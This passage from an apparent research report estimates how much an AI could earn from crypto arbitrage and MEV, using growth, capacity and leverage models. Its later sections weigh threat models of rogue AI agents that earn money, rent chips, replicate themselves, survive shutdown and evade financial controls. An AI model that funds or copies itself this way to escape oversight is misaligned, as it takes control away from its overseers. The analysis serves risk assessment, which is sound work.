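In Sarenche and Liu's model, a searcher can beat its rivals by finding more opportunities in time to bid on them, or by getting more value out of an opportunity that others have found too. Speed, capital, low fees, order flow and partners' trust all help with one or both of these.

Intelligence should help most with finding opportunities. In the 2023 arbitrage data, the nine leading contracts in the group that made rare, high-margin trades kept a median of 71% of their revenue. The 11 leading high-volume contracts kept a median of 18%, and the 58 least profitable high-volume contracts kept about 1%. But all 74 contracts in the high-margin group earned only $1.2 million between them that year. An AI that found as many additional trades of this kind as they did would have earned about the same amount, but nobody knows how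 many such trades every bot missed.

There is less room to improve the calculation of a trade. In the two-pool arbitrage described earlier, a formula gives the best size, and a bot that traded only 70% of it still made 91% of the maximum profit. Choosing among many routes is harder. Ye and colleagues simulated a bot that learns which routes between chains tend to succeed. It keeps an estimate ρ of each route's chance of success and updates it after every attempt:

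after a success, new ρ = ρ + η(1 − ρ)

after a failure, new ρ = (1 − η)ρ

Here η sets how quickly the bot learns. If η is 0.1, a success raises the estimate ρ from 50% to 55%, and a failure lowers it to 45%. The bot usually takes the route with the highest ρ times expected profit, and occasionally tries a random one. It earned 11% more on average than standard methods. The method takes only a few lines of ordinary code, so established searchers can use it too.

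An AI can write faster programs and choose better locations for its servers, but it can't make signals travel faster. Light covers about 200 km of glass fiber in a millisecond. *The Block Auction Infrastructure Race*, a post on the Flashbots forum, reports that at the busiest point of Ethereum's block auctions in 2024, the leading bid changed about every 15 milliseconds. News of a bid would take that long to reach a server 3,000 km away. But most auctions ended later, after the bidding had slowed, when order flow often mattered more than speed.

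Greater intelligence does little to make up for a lack of capital or for high fees. If an AI can afford only a small trade between chains, gas and bridge fees can cancel the profit, however well it plans the trade. A customer paying Binance's standard trading fees would lose money on the average CEX-DEX arbitrage.

An AI also can't see private trades unless someone shares them with it. It might predict some, as the bots that targeted predictable traders on Base did. It would need partners to get direct access, and they may value a record of profitable trades more than the AI's intelligence.

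### Did Kayle show that a newcomer can win?

Kayle was a minor CEX-DEX searcher until about June 2024, then became one of the three leaders within months. Wu and colleagues found that it sent 52% of its volume to the builder Titan and 45% to Beaverbuild. But it sent its more valuable trades to Titan, and paid Titan about twice as much as all other builders combined.

The two businesses seem to have strengthened each other. Titan tended to win more blocks on days after Kayle's trades in Titan's blocks made up a larger share of the market (a correlation of 0.66). The effect in the other direction was about as strong. This is likely because Kayle's tips let Titan bid more for blocks, and Titan's success got more of Kayle's trades onto the chain.

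Kayle soon lost part of its gains. According to Rosenmayr and Samadi, by April 2025 Wintermute and SCP had reduced other searchers' share and together held more than 75% of the market. The team behind Kayle later appeared to be using a new contract. In 2026 a different newcomer, the contract 0xbdb3ba, caught up with Wintermute.

Newcomers can therefore overtake the leaders, but Kayle is weak evidence that a program could do it alone. Kayle traded an average of about $71 million a day over the 19 months of the study, which requires large balances and an exchange account. Its owner may have been an established trading firm that was new only to this market. Meanwhile, of the 23 searchers that Wu and colleagues tracked, the number active fell to 11.

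### Where could an AI find easier profits?

Small tokens are a promising place to start. Wu and colleagues report that searchers who specialized in them typically captured 0.2% to 1.2% of each trade's value before tips, compared with less than 0.1% for those who traded major tokens. The specialists' typical trades were below $5,000, so most brought in less than $60. A programmer might not spend a day on a token that would earn a few hundred dollars in total, but an AI could do the work for much less.

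Vitalik Buterin made a related argument in January 2024, quoted in The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap*. He said the most promising uses keep a market's rules but replace its players with AIs, which lets the market work "at a much more micro scale". That would make more small trades worth pursuing, but if many AIs competed for them, they would bid away the profits. The total profit is also modest. The 16 CEX-DEX searchers outside the top three kept at most $40 million over 19 months, or about $25 million a year, and some of that came from major tokens.

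New chains are another opportunity because few bots compete there at first. The agents that Wen and colleagues tested moved each strategy to BNB Chain within hours, which could give an AI a head start on searchers who adapt their bots by hand. Arbitrage profits on Robinhood Chain totaled about $4 million before tips in the chain's first two months. An AI that got there first might have taken a large part of that, but it would have to wait for another chain to launch to do it again.

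A single AI could also run many strategies at once and reuse its code and data across them. Liquidations pay mostly during crashes, while arbitrage brings in smaller amounts more regularly, so running both would make its income steadier. Its capital would limit how much it could do at once, because a balance on one chain can't pay for a trade on another at the same moment.

Better code could also prevent losses. The owner of jaredfromsubway.eth lost millions of dollars to a trap that a simple software change would have stopped. An AI that checked every approval and tested its own contract for flaws might have avoided the theft, though attackers could use a similar AI to design better traps.

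New mathematics might find profitable routes that current methods miss, at least until rivals worked out the method from the bot's public trades.

An AI that was good at business could follow Kayle's example by choosing a builder that wants to grow and offering it valuable trades. It would still have to find those trades, and for CEX-DEX arbitrage it would also need a person or company to hold the exchange account.

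### Why might winning more trades bring in little money?

Suppose an AI could get 5% more out of every trade than its best rival, and the rival bid everything it could earn. The AI would win every auction but keep only the extra 5%. Searchers take in $235 million to $560 million each year, so the AI would keep $12 million to $28 million. To keep $100 million, the low estimate of what all searchers keep today, it would have to get 18% to 43% more out of every trade than its best rival.

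These figures leave out any new trades the AI found. It could also earn more at first, because rivals bid less than the full value of a trade when they don't expect strong competition. The AI could beat their usual bids by a small amount until they noticed they were losing and bid more.

Established firms can also buy or build their own AI. Ang quotes Liz Martin, head of Coinbase Institutional, as saying that algorithmic traders "have been using machine learning forever". Trading firms already train their own language models, and Optiver and Hudson River Trading are building AI labs (McMurray, *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*, 2026). Hedgeweek's *Citadel targets AI researchers in quant team expansion push* (2026) reports that Citadel is recruiting from AI labs.

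A firm with these tools may use them poorly or ignore trades worth a few dollars. Wintermute presumably had access to advanced AI in 2026 and still lost its clear lead.

Some people in the industry expect AI to help newcomers. Connor Howe, founder of the crypto infrastructure company Enso, told Ang that anyone can now build a crypto platform, so the hard part is attracting users and getting distribution. For searchers, the equivalent of distribution is order flow, and much of their competition is already over it.

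Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* (2026) argues instead that data, infrastructure and capital still decide who succeeds. This applies well to CEX-DEX arbitrage but less to arbitrage between pools, where the prices are public and a flash loan can supply the capital. Rosenmayr and Samadi found that no searcher dominates arbitrage between pools, which suggests that a newcomer would have a better chance there.

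### What happened in high-frequency trading?

Stock markets have had similar contests for years. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) studied races in which several firms try to trade at an outdated price before it changes, using London Stock Exchange data from 43 trading days in the fall of 2015. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the 2.2 billion messages in the data included failed attempts, so the researchers could see the losers as well as the winners.

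Aquilina and colleagues found about one race per minute for each stock in the FTSE 100 index. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, in which light travels no more than 3 km. The average race was worth about half of the smallest possible price change, but the researchers estimated that such races put about $5 billion a year at stake in stock markets worldwide. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of wins and losses.

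These results support both sides. Large sums remained available despite years of competition, but a few specialized firms took part in most of the races. An AI would have no time to reason during such a race, so it would have to do its thinking beforehand, by designing better programs and hardware. The $5 billion is the amount at stake before subtracting the firms' costs.

A smart but slower bot has a somewhat better chance on Ethereum than on a stock exchange. Rosenmayr and Samadi point out that stock exchanges usually serve whoever arrives first, so firms spend money on speed. On Ethereum, searchers bid for position, and a bot that values a trade more highly can sometimes make up for a small delay by bidding more.

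### Why does competition leave any profit at all?

If arbitrage removed every profit, nobody would pay to look for opportunities. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models this problem. An asset's return has two parts, θ and ε. A trader can pay c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who don't pay see only the price, which also moves with random changes in supply.

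If the price revealed θ completely, paying for it would be pointless. If nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing about θ, and someone could profit by learning it. When some traders pay and others don't, the market settles where both groups do equally well after the cost. In the case that Grossman and Stiglitz solved, this gives

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n,

where ρ² is now the share of the variation in θ that the price reveals, a measures dislike of risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. If n = 1 and 2ac = 0.1, about 10.5% of the variation stays hidden. Halving the cost of information reduces the hidden share to about 5.1%.

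If AI makes research cheaper for everyone, the model predicts more accurate prices and smaller gaps, and traders who pay for research still recover its cost. The model assumes that all traders face the same cost, so it doesn't imply that any of them would gain an advantage. A trader who could learn θ for less than everyone else would keep the difference.

The comparison with MEV is loose because anyone can read a pool's reserves for free. Searchers instead pay for software, servers and failed attempts, but they too will stop if they don't earn enough to cover those costs.

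### Does it matter whether everyone can rent the same AI?

A private lead can produce lasting profits, while an AI that everyone can rent mainly raises the level of competition. Wu and Öz model this kind of competition on Base. In the simplest version, where all bots work in the same way, each bot's expected profit is

profit = λV / m − K,

where λ is the expected number of opportunities in a period, V is their average value, m is the number of bots and K is the cost of running one. New bots enter until the profit is zero, which happens when m = λV / K.

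Suppose the opportunities are worth $10,000 a week and a bot costs $100 a week to run. The market then supports 100 bots. The table shows what happens if one of them gets a better AI and if they all do.

| | Bots | Weekly income | Weekly cost | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bot has the AI | 100 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| The AI halves one bot's costs | 100 | $100 | $50 | $50 for that bot |
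| The AI halves every bot's costs | 200 | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| The AI finds one bot an extra $500 of trades | 100 | $600 | $100 | $500 for that bot |
| The AI finds every bot the same extra $500 of trades | 105 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

In real markets, some searchers still make a profit because they have low fees or private access that others can't get. If everyone rented the same AI, those advantages would matter more, since software quality would no longer separate competitors.

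Renting an AI could still be profitable for a while. Bot owners who use the same model may give it different instructions, data and budgets, and the first to try a new idea can earn from it before the others catch up. But an owner who simply asks a popular model for a profitable bot will probably get one similar to those competitors already have.

### How long would the lead have to last?

A lead of a few months would be long enough for trades that need little preparation, such as arbitrage in new tokens or on new chains, because an AI could start earning from them within hours or days. The same lead would be too short to get much out of CEX-DEX arbitrage unless the AI's owner already had money, an exchange account and a builder willing to work with the AI.

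A lead of several years would be worth much more. The owner could use early profits to build up balances, qualify for lower exchange fees and win the trust of builders, though how far those profits could be reinvested is a separate question. The owner would keep these advantages even after rivals got an equally good AI.

A single new trading method may stop being profitable once rivals copy it. An AI that is better than its rivals at inventing methods could replace each one when that happens, so its advantage would last as long as it remained better at this.

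### Which observations would settle the question?

The most direct test would be a live trial lasting at least six months. An AI would run its own bot and rewrite it when conditions changed, while an experienced team ran another with the same capital, servers and access. Both would publish their addresses and all their costs, including failed attempts, model usage and wages. The trial should include at least one change to a chain's rules, because the AI should do best at adapting to change. If the AI earned more after all costs in several such trials, luck would be an unlikely explanation.

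Market data from after a much better model became available to everyone could show whether a rentable AI helps. If searchers found more trades but their combined profit stayed the same because they paid a larger share of their income in tips, that would support the view that competition passes the gains on. If newcomers' profits rose and stayed high for a year or more, the case for AI would be stronger.

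Arbitrage between pools is the best place to look for a private lead, because it needs no exchange account and has no dominant searcher. If one unknown owner started winning most of it on several chains while paying modest tips, better software would be a likely cause. Private order flow could produce the same pattern, so researchers would have to check whether the owner was winning trades that every searcher could see. They would also need the owner's records to find out whether an AI was responsible.

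## Could an AI grow a small sum into a large one this way?

An AI that won enough trades could multiply a few thousand dollars quickly, but only until it had enough money to take every trade its strategy offers. After that, extra money would earn nothing unless the AI found new strategies or started betting on prices.

### Rate of return and capacity

A strategy's rate of return is its profit divided by the money used to earn it. Its capacity is the most it can earn in a given time, no matter how much money is available. MEV strategies can have a very high rate of return but a small capacity.

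In the arbitrage between two pools described earlier, for example, spending more than the best amount pushes the two prices past each other, so the profit falls.

| USDC spent | Profit before gas and tips | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 10,860 | $353 | 3.3% |
| 21,719 (best size) | $470 | 2.2% |
| 43,438 | $19 | 0.04% |

A bot with $10 million would make the same $470 as a bot with $21,719.

The CEX-DEX searchers that Wu and colleagues studied differ in a similar way. The table averages their estimated profits over the 19 months of the study, although some may have traded for only part of that time.

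| Searcher | Traded per day | Kept per $10,000 traded | Kept per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | $129 million | $3.25 | $42,000 |
| Shen | $21 million | $9.59 | $20,400 |
| Karma | $1.2 million | $37 | $4,300 |
| Akali | $85,000 | $56 | $480 |

Akali kept 17 times as much of each dollar traded as Wintermute did, but Wintermute made almost 90 times as much money. Profit per dollar traded is not the same as return on capital, because a searcher can trade the same money many times a day. Outsiders don't know how much capital the searchers use.

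### A simple model of growth

Let K be the bot's capital, r its daily rate of return and C the most the strategy can earn in a day. Then

daily profit = the smaller of rK and C.

If the bot reinvests its profit, its capital grows exponentially until it reaches C/r. From then on it grows by a fixed amount each day.

Suppose an AI starts with $10,000, earns 1% a day and can make at most $2,000 a day. It reaches $200,000 after about 300 days. After two years it has about $1.06 million, compared with $14.3 million without the ceiling.

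Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matters most.

| Change | Capital after two years |
|---|---|
| None | $1.06 million |
| Daily return of 2% instead of 1% | $1.33 million |
| Starting capital of $100,000 instead of $10,000 | $1.52 million |
| Ceiling of $4,000 a day instead of $2,000 | $1.84 million |

Doubling the ceiling adds more than starting with ten times the money. All these inputs are assumptions chosen to show how the model works. A return of 1% a day would be extraordinary in most markets, and $2,000 a day is about twice what the 11 most profitable high-volume arbitrage contracts on Ethereum averaged in 2023.

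A bot's own capital hardly matters for strategies that a flash loan can fund. The bot can earn the most the strategy allows from its first day, but reinvesting its profits won't increase that amount.

The limit on how much a strategy can earn can also fall. Arbitrage profit on Ethereum, for example, dropped by almost two thirds between 2024 and 2025. An AI could find that the opportunity had shrunk while it was still building up its capital.

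### Adding costs and one large loss

Suppose the AI also spends $50 a day on models, servers and data. An agent calling Claude Fable 5 every 15 minutes would spend $47 a day on the model alone. Costs take half of the first day's $100 profit, and the bot needs about 370 days to reach $200,000. After two years it has about $906,000. If its costs were $100 a day, it would never grow, because a 1% daily return on $10,000 would only cover them.

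Suppose a trap like the one that emptied jaredfromsubway.eth takes 90% of the bot's money after one year. The bot has about $194,000 by then, all of it in use, and is left with $19,400. It needs almost nine months to recover, and ends the second year with about $401,000.

| | Capital after two years |
|---|---|
| No ceiling, no costs | $14.3 million |
| Ceiling of $2,000 a day | $1.06 million |
| Ceiling and costs of $50 a day | $906,000 |
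| Ceiling, costs and one 90% loss | $401,000 |

A thief who took everything would end the experiment unless someone supplied more money. If the chance of such a theft were one in a thousand each day, the bot would have a 48% chance of lasting two years.

The ceiling makes savings easier to protect. Once the bot has more than $200,000, it can move the excess to a separate address without reducing its income, and use that money to start again after a theft.

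### What could the income buy?

An AI might want money to run more copies of itself or to train a better model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The AI in the example could not afford that even at its $2,000 ceiling. Wintermute's estimated $24.3 million over 19 months, or $42,000 a day, would cover the AI use of 17 such researchers. That estimate is an upper bound, and if Wintermute kept only the 10% that Greenfield assumed, its earnings would cover five.

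Some researchers use far more, up to $23,000 a day according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). The sums are rising quickly, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. If the median kept doubling at that pace, then after about four months Wintermute's whole income would cover only one researcher's use.

The AI could instead rent chips and run a model whose weights anyone can download. Nvidia's H100, an older chip, rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the lower price, one H100 costs about $66 a day.

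| Who earns it | Kept per day | Median OpenAI researchers' AI use it would cover | H100s it would rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mixed arbitrage bot on Base, 2023–2025 | $11 | 0.004 | 0.2 |
| One of the 11 top high-volume arbitrage contracts on Ethereum, 2023 | $1,000 | 0.4 | 15 |
| Wintermute's CEX-DEX arbitrage, 2023–2025 | $42,000 | 17 | 640 |
| All searchers together, 2026 estimate | $274,000–$904,000 | 114–377 | 4,200–13,700 |

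Newer chips cost more to rent. On November 28, Nvidia's B200 rented for $9.52 an hour and its B300 for $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Renting 10,000 B200s for a 90-day training run would cost about $206 million for the chips alone. Wintermute's arbitrage income would take more than 13 years to cover that. Even if one AI captured everything that all searchers keep, it would need between seven months and two years. The leading AI companies use larger clusters.

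Having the money doesn't guarantee a supply of chips either. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes on-demand capacity as sold out for every type of chip in early 2026. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March. At that price, renting 640 H100s for a year would cost about $13 million, a large commitment for a business whose income can fall by two thirds in a year.

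### What do AI-risk researchers assume about income?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has studied how AI agents outside human control might earn money, acquire chips and run more copies of themselves. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. Their main revenue example is business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to trick a company into sending them money. The paper estimates that rogue agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5% of that market.

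MEV could not support that scenario. A 5% share of what searchers keep would be $5 million to $17 million a year, enough to rent about 210 to 690 H100s. An AI would need most or all of the searchers' profit to match the income in METR's example. The 5% share is an assumption, so the comparison shows only that much more money is available from fraud than from MEV, not that an AI could capture 5% of the fraud money.

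Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set a lower bar. They call an agent self-funding if its expected revenue at least covers its costs:

E[R] ≥ inference + tools + cloud servers + transaction fees + failures and retries.

Qu and colleagues describe an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a system that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with that revenue and that cost would make a profit of only about $32 a week. Qu and colleagues find little evidence that agents can support themselves for long, and warn that profit opportunities decay.

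Their next stage is an agent that spends its surplus on copies of itself, which can then earn money and copy themselves. Ten copies of a freelance business might do ten times the work, but ten copies of an MEV bot would compete for the same trades. If ten copies of the bot in the example shared the $2,000 ceiling and each cost $50 a day, their combined profit would be $1,500 a day, down from $1,950 for one. Forty copies would only break even. Copies could still help the agent survive a shutdown, or raise the total profit if they worked on different chains and strategies.

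It may be easier for software to buy servers than to earn the money for them. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents that rent servers with Bitcoin and pass their economic settings on to their copies. A person starts the first agent. The researchers ran the agents' code in a replica of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace, so they tested whether the system works, not whether real customers would keep paying for it.

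### Could anyone stop an AI from earning this way?

Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that it may be impossible to stop an agent from making money this way, because no bank can block its transactions and nobody can easily tell its address from a person's. An agent could use ordinary trading or staking to pay for computing power, then use that power for a cyberattack or other harm. Marino and Juels add that routine trading might go unnoticed until it was too late to prevent the harm.

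MEV bots already trade this way anonymously, which supports the first part of this argument. Marino and Juels accept that authorities can act where cryptocurrency is exchanged for ordinary money, and that the issuers of some dollar tokens can freeze those tokens. An agent that held ETH and bought services from companies that accept it would avoid some of these controls. Qu and colleagues list several such companies, including OpenRouter, which sells access to language models.

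Marino and Juels give no figures for how much an agent could earn. Staking means locking up tokens to help run a blockchain in return for a reward. It can absorb more money than MEV, but at a lower rate of return. At an assumed 3% a year, $10,000 would earn 82 cents a day. An agent would need about $29 million to earn the $2,400 a day that the median OpenAI researcher's AI use costs.

Their best-known example of a rich agent is Truth Terminal, whose holdings reportedly passed $1 million after it promoted a token it owned, so it isn't evidence about trading income either.

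But a low ceiling on earnings gives little protection against harm that costs little to cause. An agent earning $2,000 a day could rent about 30 H100s continuously, enough to run many copies of a smaller model. The earnings figures are evidence against an AI paying for frontier training with MEV, but much weaker evidence against one paying its own running costs while doing something else.

### What happens after the ceiling?

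An AI with $1 million and a strategy that can't use any more money could bet on the prices of major currencies or stocks. These markets are deep enough to absorb far more. But these bets aren't atomic, so the AI can lose money on any of them.

Let μ be the expected daily return, σ its standard deviation and L the size of the position relative to the AI's capital. If the AI keeps L constant, its capital typically grows each day by about

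Lμ − L²σ²/2.

The second term grows with the square of L, so large positions can ruin a trader whose bets are good on average. Suppose the AI has a remarkable edge of 0.2% a day and σ is 3.74%, the daily volatility that Ye and colleagues estimated for ETH.

| Position relative to capital | Expected return per day | Typical growth per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.13% | Doubles in about 530 days |
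| 1.43 (best size) | 0.29% | 0.14% | Doubles in about 485 days |
| 5 | 1.00% | −0.75% | Halves in about 93 days |

With fivefold leverage, the AI's expected return is 1% a day, the same as in the arbitrage example, but its account typically shrinks. Many of the agents that traded perpetual futures in DX Research Group's 2026 trial used about that much leverage.

With the best position size, an AI that started with $1.06 million would need about ten years to reach the $206 million for the training run. A better forecaster could get there much sooner, because the highest possible growth rate rises with the square of the edge. With an edge of 0.4% a day and a position of 2.86 times its capital, the AI would need about two and a half years. But if it had overestimated its skill and its true edge was 0.2% a day, a position of that size would produce no growth.
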